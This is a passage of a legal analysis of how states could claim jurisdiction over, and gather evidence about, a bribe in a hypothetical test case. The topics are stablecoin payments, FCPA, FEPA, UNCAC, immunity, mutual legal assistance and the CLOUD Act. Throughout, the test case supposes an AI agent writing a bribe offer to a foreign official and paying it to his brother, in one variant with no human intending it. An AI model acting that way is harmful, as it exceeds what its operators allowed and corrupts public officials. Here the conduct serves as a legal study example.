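To pay the brother, the AI agent sends a command to the wallet program, which signs the transfer and broadcasts it to the blockchain's network. Computers in many countries check the signature and the balance, agree on the next batch of transfers and add it to their own copies of the ledger. This lowers the balance at the company's address and raises the one at the brother's.

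No bank debits an account during the payment, so there is no correspondent bank. The stablecoin's issuer can block an address, but it does not have to approve each payment. After the transfer, the issuer owes the same number of dollars to a different holder, and its reserves do not move. The tokens do not pass through New York either. A copy of the ledger in Virginia shows the brother's new balance, but so does a copy in Frankfurt.

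In *Ho*, the Second Circuit expressly left open whether cash flown over the United States from Hong Kong to Uganda would have gone "to" or "from" the United States. Stablecoins are more like that cash than like Ho's wire transfer, because their value moves without an entry at an American bank. The argument for jurisdiction may be even weaker for stablecoins, since the cash would at least have passed through American airspace.

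### The links that remain

**The issuer's seat.** The seat of a stablecoin's issuer is a weak basis for jurisdiction over a bribe paid in that coin. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who transfers a stablecoin from an American issuer transfers a claim on a company in the United States. But a $100 bill is also a liability of the Federal Reserve, and a person who hands one to an official in State P has not sent money to the United States. If the issuer's seat were enough, El Salvador could also claim jurisdiction over bribes all over the world, because Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, has its seat there.

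**Minting and redemption.** The issuer creates, or "mints", tokens when a customer sends it dollars, and cancels them when a holder returns them for dollars. Both usually involve a bank. Suppose the company got the tokens by wiring $60,000 from London to the issuer's account in New York. That money went to the United States, so the dispute about "through" would not arise. If the director already planned the bribe, the wire would be a better basis for a laundering charge than Ho's.

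However, the large issuers deal mostly with exchanges and other institutions, so a company that wants $60,000 in tokens will more likely buy them from an exchange that already holds them. The company may also have bought them months earlier for ordinary expenses, before anyone thought of a bribe. Redemption is an even weaker link, because although the exchange in the United Arab Emirates may eventually return the brother's tokens to the issuer, it would do so for its own reasons, probably together with many other customers' tokens.

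In a 2022 civil complaint against Ian Balina, a promoter of crypto tokens, the SEC argued that payments on the Ethereum blockchain took place in the United States because more of the computers that validated them were there than in any other country. This is a poor basis for a criminal charge, because the payer does not choose which computers validate the payment and any country with such computers could make a similar claim.

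A company's own servers are a better link to a state. In *Williams v. Binance* (2024), a civil case about token sales, the Second Circuit let investors' claims proceed partly because the exchange had allegedly matched their orders on servers in the United States. By analogy, if the company in the test case used a wallet provider that kept the key and signed the payments on American machines, a prosecutor could argue that the tokens were sent from the United States. No criminal court appears to have ruled on this argument.

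**The exchange.** The brother sold his tokens for ordinary money to an exchange in the United Arab Emirates. If he knew that the tokens came from a bribe, he handled criminal proceeds there, and the country has a strong claim to prosecute him for laundering. The United Arab Emirates is not a Party to the Convention, but it is a member of UNCAC, which requires members to cover the laundering of proceeds from crimes committed abroad, as long as the original conduct was a crime in both countries. The claim against the director is much weaker, because he did not deal with the exchange and may not have known that the brother would use it.

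**The wallet holder's country.** In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), a civil fraud case, an English judge took the provisional view that a crypto asset is located where its owner is domiciled. On that view, the tokens went from the United Kingdom to State P without entering the United States. This adds little for the bribery charge, because the place where the brother gained control of the tokens already counts as a place where the bribe was given.

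| Link | State in the test case | Strength against the payer | Tested in court? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar wire through New York, for comparison | United States | Strong for laundering, doubtful under section 78dd-3 | Yes, for laundering |
| Wire to the issuer to mint tokens | United States | Strong if the payer already intended the bribe | Only for ordinary bank transfers |
| Issuer's seat | United States | Weak | Apparently not |
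| Redemption by an exchange | United States | Weak | Apparently not |
| Computers that keep the ledger | Many states | Very weak | Argued in a civil case |
| Wallet provider's signing servers | Depends on the provider | Arguable | Only a civil case about an exchange's servers |
| Exchange that cashes the tokens | United Arab Emirates | Weak, though strong against the brother | Apparently not for a stablecoin bribe |
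| Recipient's control of the wallet | State P | Strong | Only civil cases on where crypto assets are located |

### The three transfers

If the UK company had paid the brother by dollar wire, American prosecutors would have a reasonable laundering case in Variant A, because the director ordered the payment to further a bribe, the money would have cleared in New York, and $60,000 is well above the threshold. In Variant B, the case would again depend on the director's intention, and in Variant C the charge would fail for lack of intention wherever the money went.

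Paying in stablecoins is not a defence. In *United States v. Ulbricht* (2014), a case about the online drug market Silk Road, a federal judge in New York held that bitcoin payments could be money laundering. The statute also counts related transactions together, so the prosecution could add up the three transfers to reach $10,000.

The laundering charge is hard to connect to the United States. Suppose the model wrote the command for the second transfer in Virginia and everything else ran in Ireland. The laundering statute defines "conducts" to include initiating a transaction, so a prosecutor could argue that the company initiated this transfer partly in the United States. But section 1956(a)(2)(A) also requires funds to enter or leave the country, and these tokens went from a UK company's wallet to a wallet in State P. Another part of the statute covers transactions inside the United States,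 but a promotion charge under that part requires money that is already the proceeds of crime, and the company's money was clean.

The American case therefore probably fails for all three transfers, unless the company wired dollars to the issuer to fund them or used a wallet provider that signed the payments in the United States. Article 7 is also of little use to Ireland, because no money passed through an Irish account. A laundering charge there would again depend on the disputed question of whether a server's work counts as an act in Ireland.

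Investigators should also look at how State P pays for the port. A $2 million contract may well be paid in dollars, and the payments would clear through New York even though the bribe did not. Paying an invoice does not promote the bribe, so prosecutors would need another offence, such as section 1957, which covers bank transactions of more than $10,000 in money derived from certain crimes. The money arguably becomes proceeds only once the company has it, so the first payment might not qualify, but a later transfer of the same money could. In the United Kingdom, contract payments into the company's London account could also support a laundering charge.

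### The bribery count against Sam Bankman-Fried

The best-known charge of bribing foreign officials in cryptocurrency was brought against Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX and controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. In 2021 the Chinese authorities froze Alameda trading accounts that held more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency. According to the indictment, as Kitco (2023) reported, Bankman-Fried ordered a payment of about $40 million in cryptocurrency from Alameda's main trading account to a private wallet after lobbying failed to release the accounts. In March 2023 prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to violate the FCPA, alleging that the money was for one or more Chinese officials, but the charge never reached a jury.

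By then the Bahamas had extradited him. Extradition treaties normally contain a rule of "speciality", under which the receiving state may try a person only for the offences covered by the surrender, unless the surrendering state agrees to more. Bankman-Fried consented to extradition in December 2022, but Courthouse News reports that he signed an affidavit that purportedly limited his consent to eight counts. Prosecutors later added five more, including the bribery count.

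Prosecutors argued that they could add charges after extradition because the treaty lets the United States ask for consent to them, according to Fortune (2023). Bankman-Fried went to court in the Bahamas, where the Supreme Court held in June 2023 that he had a right to contest the additional charges before the Bahamian government consented to them, according to CryptoSlate's *Prosecutors withdraw 5 charges against Sam Bankman-Fried*. That could have taken months, and his trial was due in October, so prosecutors severed the five counts from the rest of the case.

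Because of the rule, prosecutors also dropped one of the original eight counts, which concerned campaign finance. Newsday (2023) reported that the Bahamian authorities did not consider it part of the extradition because it was missing from the warrant. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on the other seven. In December 2023 the government said it would not seek a second trial on the severed counts, and an appeals court upheld the convictions and his 25-year sentence on 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried Loses Appeal of Conviction for FTX Fraud* (2026).

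No court therefore decided whether the $40 million was a bribe. Even a trial would have done little to clarify whether a crypto payment creates jurisdiction, because Bankman-Fried is an American citizen and the FCPA covers him whatever currency he uses. The extradition rule matters more for the test case, because the treaty between the United States and the United Kingdom contains a similar one. If the United Kingdom extradited the director on a laundering charge alone, American prosecutors would generally need British consent to add a bribery charge based on the same payment.

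### Cases since then

Brief searches in early December 2026 found no prosecution from 2025 or 2026 for bribing a foreign official in cryptocurrency, though there may have been one. The nearest recent example concerns a Chinese official's conduct in China. *Anti-corruption compliance and enforcement risks in the digital assets space* (Markley, Arkin and Potts, 2025) reports that the Communist Party expelled Yao Qian, the first head of digital currency research at China's central bank, in 2024 over allegations that he took large bribes in digital currencies from technology companies.

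American prosecutors still bring laundering charges against foreigners over payments made through banks. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that Peter Weinzierl, an Austrian banker extradited from the United Kingdom, pleaded guilty in June 2026 in a laundering case connected with bribes by the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht. But a month earlier, the Justice Department had asked a judge to dismiss its case against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over alleged bribes in India, and it later argued that India was better placed to handle the matter.

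Under guidelines from June 2025, the department gives priority to bribery that harms identifiable American companies or national security, and it is less likely to pursue small payments. A $60,000 bribe by a British company would be a low priority unless an American company had bid for the port, even if the payment had gone through New York. The department's priorities could change before the case became too old to prosecute. Markley and colleagues note that prosecutors have five years to bring an FCPA bribery charge, which is longer than a presidential term.

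## Jurisdiction over the official who takes the bribe

The Convention does not require any state to prosecute the State P official, because it covers only offering, promising or giving a bribe. State P has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because the official holds office and read the offer there. Its prosecutors can charge the official without deciding where the model ran or which countries the payment passed through.

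### What UNCAC requires

Some articles of the United Nations Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) require states to adopt a law, some require them only to consider adopting one, and others leave the choice to them.

| Article | What it covers | Duty or choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15(a) | Making it a crime to bribe the state's own officials | Mandatory |
| 15(b) | Making it a crime for those officials to ask for or take a bribe | Mandatory |
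| 16(1) | Making it a crime to bribe a foreign official in international business | Mandatory |
| 16(2) | Making it a crime for a foreign official to ask for or take a bribe | The state must only consider it |
| 42(1) | Jurisdiction over offences on the state's territory, ships and aircraft | Mandatory |
| 42(2) | Jurisdiction over offences by its nationals, against its nationals or against the state itself | Optional |
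| 42(3) | Jurisdiction over a suspect in the country whom the state won't extradite solely because the suspect is its national | Mandatory |
| 42(4) | Jurisdiction over any other suspect in the country whom the state does not extradite | Optional |

State P must therefore treat the official's conduct as a crime and allow its courts to try it. If the official had agreed to the bribe at a conference in Dubai, State P might need one of the optional grounds in Article 42(2), though most states can try their own officials for corruption abroad.

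State P can also charge the payer. Article 15(a) applies to anyone who bribes State P's officials, whatever the payer's nationality, and is slightly easier to prove than the foreign bribery offence because prosecutors need not show that the payer wanted business. Article 26 requires State P to make companies liable, but the penalties may be civil or administrative rather than criminal. In Variant B, Article 28 would help because it allows a court to infer intention from the objective facts. In Variant C there is no intention to infer, so State P has no better case against the company than British prosecutors do.

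### What stands in State P's way

The director and the company are in London, as are most of the assets State P could seize from them. State P can probably put the most pressure on them through the contract. Article 34 lets a state treat corruption as a relevant factor in proceedings to annul a contract or withdraw a concession. If State P's law allows this without a conviction, the state could cancel the $2 million contract without arresting anyone. This might work even in Variant C, where the official committed a crime but the company did not.

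It is harder to prosecute an official who controls the prosecutors, or has friends who do. Article 36 requires a specialised anti-corruption body with the "necessary independence", and Article 30(2) requires an "appropriate balance" between the immunities a state gives its own officials and its ability to prosecute them. Both requirements are subject to the state's own legal system, and neither lets another state take over a case that State P has suppressed. A minister who can dismiss the chief prosecutor may avoid prosecution until the government changes. Prosecutors under such pressure might also charge the foreign company but not the official.

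If another UNCAC state asked for the official's extradition and State P refused on the ground of nationality, Article 44(11) would oblige State P to pass the case to its own prosecutors at the other state's request. But those would be the same prosecutors, and they could still decide not to charge.

Under Article 20 of UNCAC, states must also consider creating an offence of illicit enrichment, which an official commits by growing much richer than lawful income can explain. The offence can help when prosecutors cannot prove the bribe. It would be less useful here because Article 20 refers only to the official's own assets, and the tokens went to the brother. A prosecutor would have to show that the brother was holding them for the official.

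### Two officials on trial in London

When State P does nothing, another state may be able to prosecute the official. The UK's Bribery Act applies to people who ask for or accept bribes as well as to those who pay them, and it has no exception for foreign officials.

Romy Andrianarisoa, chief of staff to the president of Madagascar, approached the British gemstone company Gemfields through an intermediary, and she and a French associate sought large payments for help with a mining venture, according to the National Crime Agency's *Audio released as former Chief of Staff to Madagascan President sentenced*. Tobin's *Madagascan president’s ex-aide convicted of offering mining licence for bribes* reports that Gemfields became suspicious and went to the agency, which sent in an undercover officer posing as a consultant. Andrianarisoa was the first foreign public official convicted under the Act,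 according to Latham & Watkins' *Former Aide to Madagascan President Sentenced for Soliciting Bribes From UK-Based Company* (2024). The case was unusually favourable to the prosecution because the company cooperated from the start, the officer could record the conversations, and Andrianarisoa came to London to negotiate.

A UK jury acquitted Diezani Alison-Madueke, Nigeria's oil minister from 2010 to 2015, of all six charges on 17 June 2026, after more than 46 hours of deliberation. Prosecutors had alleged that oil and gas businessmen gave her a life of luxury in London while they sought contracts in Nigeria. According to The Straits Times' *Nigeria's ex-oil minister Alison-Madueke cleared of all charges in UK corruption trial*, the prosecution did not allege that she had given contracts to the wrong bidders, only that it was improper for her to accept the benefits. She said she had taken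 no bribes and that she or the state had repaid the spending.

Some of the difficulties came from trying a Nigerian official outside Nigeria. MyJoyOnline's *Ex-Nigeria oil minister cleared in UK bribery trial* reports her testimony that documents proving the repayments were seized from her home in Abuja and never produced. The indictment named six of the alleged payers, but none were charged, and her barrister asked why Nigeria had not sought to prosecute her. But Nigeria had brought its own cases. allAfrica's *UK Court Acquits Ex-Petroleum Minister Diezani Alison-Madueke of Bribery Charges* reports that some of them stalled because she was in the United Kingdom, though Nigerian courts ordered the forfeiture of assets linked to her.

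British prosecutors had a territorial link in both cases. They would struggle to find one in the test case, because the official stayed in State P, has no British nationality or residence, and dealt with software in Ireland.

### The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act

The FCPA punishes people who bribe foreign officials, but not the officials themselves. American prosecutors used to charge the officials with money laundering instead. In a case about uniforms for the Honduran police, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Men Charged in International Bribery and Money Laundering Scheme* announced FCPA charges against only the two alleged payers. The third defendant, former Honduran official Francisco Cosenza, faced laundering charges. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, according to a department release reposted by Compliance Alliance.

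Congress filled the gap in December 2023 with the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act (FEPA). The version now in force comes from U.S. Congress' *Foreign Extortion Prevention Technical Corrections Act* (2024), which replaced the first one in July 2024. The offence has these elements:

- The defendant is a foreign official, or someone selected to become one.
- The official "corruptly" demands, seeks, accepts or agrees to accept something of value, directly or indirectly. It may be for another person, so a payment to a brother counts.
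- The official uses the mail or some means of interstate commerce to do so.
- The official offers something in return, such as an official decision, a breach of duty or influence with the government.
- The exchange is connected with obtaining, keeping or directing business.

The maximum sentence is 15 years, three times that for an FCPA bribery count. The Act applies to conduct abroad if the bribe comes, or is meant to come, from an American citizen, an American company, a listed company, or someone who works for either kind of company. A bribe from any other foreign person or company counts only if the official, or someone acting for the official, is in the United States at the time.

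FEPA probably does not apply, because the UK company is neither American nor listed and the official was in State P. The American developer does not change this, since the official took nothing from it. But if the brother was in New York when he gave the AI agent his wallet address on the official's behalf, his presence there could satisfy the territorial condition.

For listed companies, FEPA borrows a general definition from American securities law that covers anyone who issues a security, while the FCPA covers only companies that register securities or file reports in the United States. Read literally, FEPA would reach an official who took a bribe from almost any company with shares, including the UK company. Steptoe takes the Act to mean US issuers, and a court would probably agree, because the literal reading would leave little purpose for the separate rule about officials in the United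 States. Even on the literal reading, prosecutors would have to show that the official used interstate commerce, and an email from State P to Ireland might not qualify.

Nitz and Hawes (2024), in *The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, point out that FEPA is also broader than the FCPA because it has no exception for small payments that speed up routine work, and no defence for payments allowed by the written law of the official's country. The July 2024 text added neither. Nitz and Hawes also expect FEPA to make some extraditions easier, because extradition usually requires dual criminality, and more countries punish bribe-taking by their own officials than punish foreign bribery. That would help little if the official stays in State P and State P does not extradite its nationals.

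### The consul general in Atlanta

The first FEPA defendant is Ada Evila Serrano Nuñez, who was Honduras's consul general in Atlanta from July 2022 to March 2026. A grand jury indicted her on 1 September 2026, and FBI agents arrested her at Atlanta's airport on 15 November. No court has tried the charges.

A Tennessee company drove Honduran citizens to the consulate and booked their appointments. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Brings First-Ever Prosecution Under The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026), prosecutors allege that from about July 2023 Serrano made the company pay cash for every client it brought. The company charged clients about $300 each, which covered the journey and the bribe. The payments to Serrano allegedly totaled more than $375,000. FOX 5 Atlanta's *How a former Honduran diplomat allegedly extorted $375K from travelers* reports that the largest delivery in the court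 records was $4,900. Staff allegedly passed most of the cash to her two sons, who put it into their own bank accounts in deposits of $100 to $6,000. Prosecutors charged the sons and a former employee in a separate complaint.

Serrano faces one count of violating FEPA, one of conspiring to violate it and one of conspiring to launder money. According to Steptoe's analysis, the FEPA conspiracy count covers August 2024, just after the current text took effect, to March 2026. The laundering conspiracy count covers July 2023 to December 2024 and relies on Honduran bribery law, so it reaches payments made before FEPA could apply. The two periods overlap by five months, probably because a different person began collecting the money after December 2024.

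The case does not settle the harder jurisdictional questions, because Serrano lived in Georgia and the company was American. An official who never left State P could also violate FEPA by taking a bribe from an American company. CBS News' *Ex-Honduran consul general, sons indicted on bribery and money laundering scheme* therefore describes the Act too narrowly as a ban on taking bribes "while inside the United States", although that description fits Serrano's case.

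### Immunity

A foreign court may have to dismiss a case against an official because of immunity, even when the law covers the conduct. Serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have personal immunity from foreign criminal courts. It covers everything they do but ends when they leave office. Other officials have immunity only for official acts, though it continues after they leave office. Neither kind of immunity prevents State P from prosecuting its own official.

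An official who handles port contracts would have to rely on the second kind of immunity. Awarding a contract is an official act, but taking $60,000 for it looks like a private one. Nitz and Hawes note that American courts deny this immunity for acts "not arguably attributable to the state", such as fraud. They also expect disputes about how the immunity fits with FEPA, under which the offence requires the official to offer an official favour in return for the bribe. Probably only the favour counts as official, so immunity should not protect the official from a bribery charge.

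Governments still disagree about exceptions to immunity for official acts. In 2016 a special rapporteur of the UN's International Law Commission proposed that this immunity should not apply to corruption. The Commission left corruption off its list of exceptions the following year, partly because some members thought that taking a bribe was never an official act. In October 2026 the head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department said that Russia opposes any exceptions (РАПСИ, *Лишение должностных лиц иммунитета недопустимо*, 2026).

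### A demand sent to an AI agent

In the test case, the AI agent made the offer. Suppose instead that the official first wrote to the address that handled the bid, demanding $60,000 be sent to the brother's wallet, and that only the AI agent read the message. The official might argue that nobody received a demand, since software is not a person.

Article 15(b) of UNCAC does not support that argument. It covers "solicitation" by an official and does not specify to whom the official must address it. A national law that follows this wording would cover the demand as soon as the official sent it, whether or not a human opened it. *Treacy*, the English case on the blackmail letter, supports the same conclusion. State P's code could be narrower, for example if it required an agreement between the official and another person.

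FEPA requires that the official seek the bribe "from" a listed company, an American or another person the statute names. The statute does not name AI agents, but the official in this example wanted the company's money and wrote to the address the company used for its bid. A demand left on the company's answering machine would be a demand to the company, and there is no good reason to treat the AI agent differently. It should not matter that the official thought a human employee was replying.

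Even if the official is guilty, prosecutors would still have to prove that someone at the company knew about the demand before they could convict the director.

### When nobody meant to pay a bribe

In Variant C, no human on the paying side had the necessary intention, so the official could argue that a bribe needs two parties and that this payment involved only one.

If the official asked for the money, the argument should fail. The jury convicted Andrianarisoa for requesting a bribe, even though Gemfields never meant to pay one and the consultant she negotiated with was an undercover officer.

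Liability for acceptance is less certain because the official may only have agreed to an offer written by software. But Article 15(b) requires intention only from the official, who must accept an undue advantage in return for acting, or not acting, in an official role. The $60,000 was undue because the official had no right to it, whatever the company intended. An official who replied "agreed" and favoured the company's bid would have met every element. The defence would be stronger in a country whose law requires a corrupt agreement, because the official could argue that there was nobody to agree with. No court appears to have decided this point in a case involving an AI agent.

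The prosecution would have more trouble if the official never replied and the tokens arrived in the brother's wallet. It would then have to prove that the official knew about the payment and accepted it in exchange for the contract.

The responsibility gap that Krook describes therefore exists only on the paying side. State P could convict the official in Variant C even though no one could convict the director or the company. The official's offence could also be the predicate offence for a laundering charge against the brother in the United Arab Emirates. In Variant D, State P could charge the official without first identifying the operator, but it would need evidence of what the official promised in return.

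## Getting the evidence from other countries

A state with a good claim to jurisdiction over a bribe may still lack the records needed to prove the bribe. British prosecutors have jurisdiction over the director in the test case, but the AI agent's logs are in Ireland, the model's developer is American, and an exchange in the United Arab Emirates holds the file that ties the wallet to the official's brother. British police cannot seize records in any of those countries. The prosecutor has to ask for them, and the records may be gone before the answer arrives.

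### What the prosecutor must prove

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles most large foreign bribery cases in England, would probably take this case. The table lists what the SFO would need in Variants A and B.

| Point to prove | Most useful record | Holder | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The director meant a bribe | Instructions to the AI agent, the warning, the wallet's limits | UK company | Depends on the company |
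| The official received an offer | Emails and other messages | UK company, the official, their email providers | Until someone deletes them |
| The AI agent wrote the offer and sent the money | Step-by-step log, including written reasoning | UK company, on servers in Ireland | Depends on the company, which may never have kept one |
| Each step ran in a particular place | Cloud records | Cloud host | Sometimes only 90 days |
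| A particular model produced the text | Model version, safeguards and test results | US developer | Depends on the developer |
| Three transfers took place | Public ledger | Anyone | Indefinitely |
| The brother controlled the wallet and cashed the tokens | Customer file | Exchange in the Emirates | At least five years under FATF standards |
| The official could influence the contract | Tender file | State P | Depends on State P's law |

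The records about the AI agent are kept for the shortest time. In 2025, AWS's standard event history went back 90 days, and AWS logged a model's input and output text only if the customer turned this on. OpenAI normally kept such text for business customers for up to 30 days. The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened. If a bribe took that long to come to light, investigators would have a week to secure the AWS event history, and the text held by OpenAI would normally have been deleted.

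A complete log may not exist. *Agentic AI as Evidence* (Riper, 2026), a guide for fraud investigators, cites a report that over half of companies admit they lack monitoring and security controls over their AI agents. If records exist, the director may not be able to withhold them as legally privileged. Riper reports that an American judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled in February 2026 that communications with AI tools do not retain privilege. If the director had asked the AI agent whether the payment was legal, an American prosecutor could probably use the question and the answer as evidence.

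### How mutual legal assistance works

Mutual legal assistance is the formal process by which one state gathers evidence for another. Article 9(1) of the OECD Convention requires each Party to give other Parties "prompt and effective legal assistance" in foreign bribery cases. This duty also covers non-criminal proceedings against companies, which matters for Parties that fine companies without convicting them. But a Party must help only as far as its own laws and treaties allow. For example, an Irish judge can order a cloud host to hand over a log only if an Irish statute permits it.

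A request from the SFO to Ireland would go roughly as follows.

1. The SFO writes a letter of request that describes the suspected offence, the facts, the records it wants and why they matter.
2. The letter goes to the Irish authority that handles such requests. Article 11 requires every Party to name one.
3. The Irish authority checks that Irish law permits the help. If it needs more information, it must tell the SFO without delay.
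4. Irish police apply to a court for an order against the cloud host.
5. The host finds the records and gives them to the police.
6. The Irish authority sends them to London, usually with a statement of where they came from, so that a British court can accept them.

The SFO can ask how the request is going, and Ireland must answer. Article 9 sets no deadline, but the post-Brexit trade agreement between the United Kingdom and the EU gives the requested state 45 days to decide on a request and another 90 to carry it out. Under the Convention's Commentaries, Parties should also make willing witnesses available, including prisoners. In an AI case the most useful witness might be an engineer at the cloud host who can explain what a log entry means.

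State P and the Emirates are not Parties to the Convention, so the SFO would rely on Article 46 of UNCAC, which sets out much the same steps. Article 46 lists what a request must contain. A state can make an urgent request orally and confirm it in writing afterwards. The requested state may refuse if the help would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". It must give reasons for refusing and must act as soon as possible, but it has no fixed time limit. The United Kingdom's bilateral treaty with the Emirates would replace most of Article 46's detailed rules for requests to the Emirates.

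Published averages for how long these requests take are old. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States took about ten months, and the European Commission used the same average in 2018. Ten months is more than three times as long as a provider keeps a log that it deletes after 90 days. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) notes that neither mutual legal assistance nor its faster EU counterpart, the European Investigation Order, was originally designed for electronic evidence.

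The SFO should therefore ask for data to be preserved before it asks for the data itself. Under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime and electronic evidence, one member can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (Council of Europe, 2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Ireland appears to be one of two countries that have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the SFO may have to rely on voluntary cooperation from Ireland or the cloud host.

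### Dual criminality when nobody meant a bribe

Many states will search premises or compel a company to produce documents for another state only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. Article 9(2) of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention treats this condition as met when the offence is "within the scope of this Convention", so a state cannot refuse on the ground that its own offence has a different name or wording. According to the OECD's Commentary 32, a state with a general law against bribing people who act for others should be able to co-operate fully with one whose law specifically covers bribing foreign officials.

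Intention is still required, because Commentary 32 refers to cases "whose facts fall within the scope" of the Convention's offences, and Article 1 covers only intentional bribery. In Variant C, the company could tell the Irish authorities that it had forbidden bribes, that no employee knew of the payments, and that the SFO was therefore investigating something that is not a crime in Ireland.

Ireland should normally reject that argument. A state that receives a request usually takes the alleged facts as given and does not try the case. The SFO does not yet know whether it is dealing with Variant A or Variant C, and the log is the evidence most likely to show which. If the letter says that a director funded the wallet, that staff could see its balance, and that three payments went to an official's brother, it describes a reasonable suspicion of intentional bribery. A letter conceding that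 nobody meant to pay a bribe would fall outside Article 9.

The argument is much stronger if the prosecuting state's offence requires no intention. Suppose Australia went further than its government has proposed and made operators liable for bribes that their AI agents pay, whether or not anyone intended them. Article 9(2) would not apply to an Australian request under that law, and a state that insisted on dual criminality could refuse it. If one country alone closed the gap in Variant C, it would struggle to get evidence from abroad until other countries changed their laws too.

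UNCAC has a similar limit. Under Article 43(2), the two states need not give the offence the same name, but a state may still decline to help if the underlying conduct is not a crime under its own law. Article 46(9) then requires it to give non-coercive help where its legal system allows. That might include published records or an interview with a willing witness, but not a court order against an unwilling cloud host.

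In Variant C, State P can make a stronger request to Ireland than the United Kingdom can. It can investigate its own official for taking a bribe, which is also an offence in Ireland and requires no intention on the company's part. If the Irish log showed that an employee had noticed the first transfer and topped up the wallet for the second, it would also be evidence against that employee. State P would generally need Ireland's consent to pass the log to the SFO, because Article 46(19) restricts the use of evidence to the case described in the request.

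### Whether bank secrecy covers a crypto exchange

Article 9(3) forbids a Party to refuse help "on the ground of bank secrecy". The 1997 Convention does not define the term, so a crypto exchange might argue that it is not a bank and that the rule does not cover its customers' files. This argument does not help the exchange in a country where only banks owe their customers secrecy, because the exchange then has no secrecy duty to rely on. It could work in a country with a separate confidentiality rule for crypto exchanges.

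EU law offers some support for reading Article 9(3) broadly. A 2024 regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) includes crypto-asset service providers in its definition of a financial institution. A related regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, matches that category to the FATF's. Neither regulation interprets the Convention, but Article 9(3) exists to stop states from shielding payment records, and investigators use a customer's file at an exchange for the same purpose as one at a bank. No court appears to have decided the point.

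Article 9(3) does not bind the Emirates, but Article 46(8) of UNCAC does, and it also bars states from refusing a request because of bank secrecy. It applies even where a bilateral treaty governs the rest of the request. An exchange's customer file would count as a financial or business record, which Article 46(3) lets a state request along with bank records. The Emirates could still object on other grounds, such as a data protection law.

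### The CLOUD Act and the UK–US agreement

In 2013 a federal judge in New York ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails for a drugs investigation. Microsoft refused because it stored the emails in Dublin. The Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft in 2016, holding that the 1986 law behind the order did not apply to data stored abroad. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the case as moot after Congress changed the law in March 2018.

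The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) requires a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. American prosecutors could therefore order an American cloud host to produce an AI agent's logs stored in Ireland without asking the Irish government.

The host would have little chance of resisting the demand by arguing that Irish law forbids disclosure. According to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the Act lets a provider ask a court to quash or modify such a demand only if the provider reasonably believes that the target is neither American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking a foreign country's law. That country must also have a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia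 do but Ireland does not. The host could still ask the court to take Irish law into account under older case law.

The CLOUD Act also lets partner countries send orders to American providers. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* reports that the agreement with the United Kingdom came into force on 3 October 2022 and that the two governments renewed it in November 2024. The agreement lifts the American ban on giving stored messages to British authorities. Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019) explains that it does not create jurisdiction over a provider or force one to produce anything. That obligation has to come from British law, which lets a judge make an "overseas production order" that normally gives the provider seven days to comply.

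The US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019) sets several conditions that matter in the test case.

- The offence must carry a maximum of at least three years in prison. Bribing a foreign official carries ten in the United Kingdom. The failure-to-prevent offence carries only a fine, so the SFO could not use the agreement if that were the only crime it suspected.
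- The order may not target an American, or anyone in the United States. The UK company qualifies as a target. If the director were also an American citizen, the SFO could not target the director's personal account.
- The order must name a specific account, person, device or other identifier. The SFO cannot ask a developer for every customer whose AI agent wrote to State P.
- The data must be something the provider holds for a user, such as stored text or records of its processing. The developer's own training and test results fall outside that definition.
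- The United Kingdom may not make an order on another government's behalf, and it needs American consent before passing the data to a third country such as State P.

According to The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies*, police and prosecutors send the orders through the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit, which must certify that each one complies.

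Britain has rarely used this route to get stored data. Lawfare reports that it made 20,142 requests to American providers up to October 2024, of which only 37 were overseas production orders. The rest came under the Investigatory Powers Act and were mostly wiretaps. An SFO team that wanted an AI agent's logs would therefore have few precedents to follow, though the low number doesn't mean that production orders fail.

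### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one EU country has been able to send a binding order for data directly to a provider's representative in another. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) calls this a major change in how European authorities get evidence across borders. Ireland will receive many of these orders because the big technology companies keep so much data there (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026).

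The SFO cannot use the system, because the United Kingdom is no longer in the EU. Ireland cannot use it on the SFO's behalf either, because Article 2(4) of the Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) excludes proceedings brought to help another state with its own case.

A French investigating judge would be much better placed to get the AI agent's log. If the UK company had a sales office in Marseille that brought it under French bribery law, the judge could order the cloud host's Irish representative to produce the log. Orders for content require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison, and bribery under French law meets that threshold. An order should normally go to the company that controls the data, which here is the suspect. The judge may send it to the host instead if approaching the company might harm the investigation, and may also tell the host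 not to inform the company.

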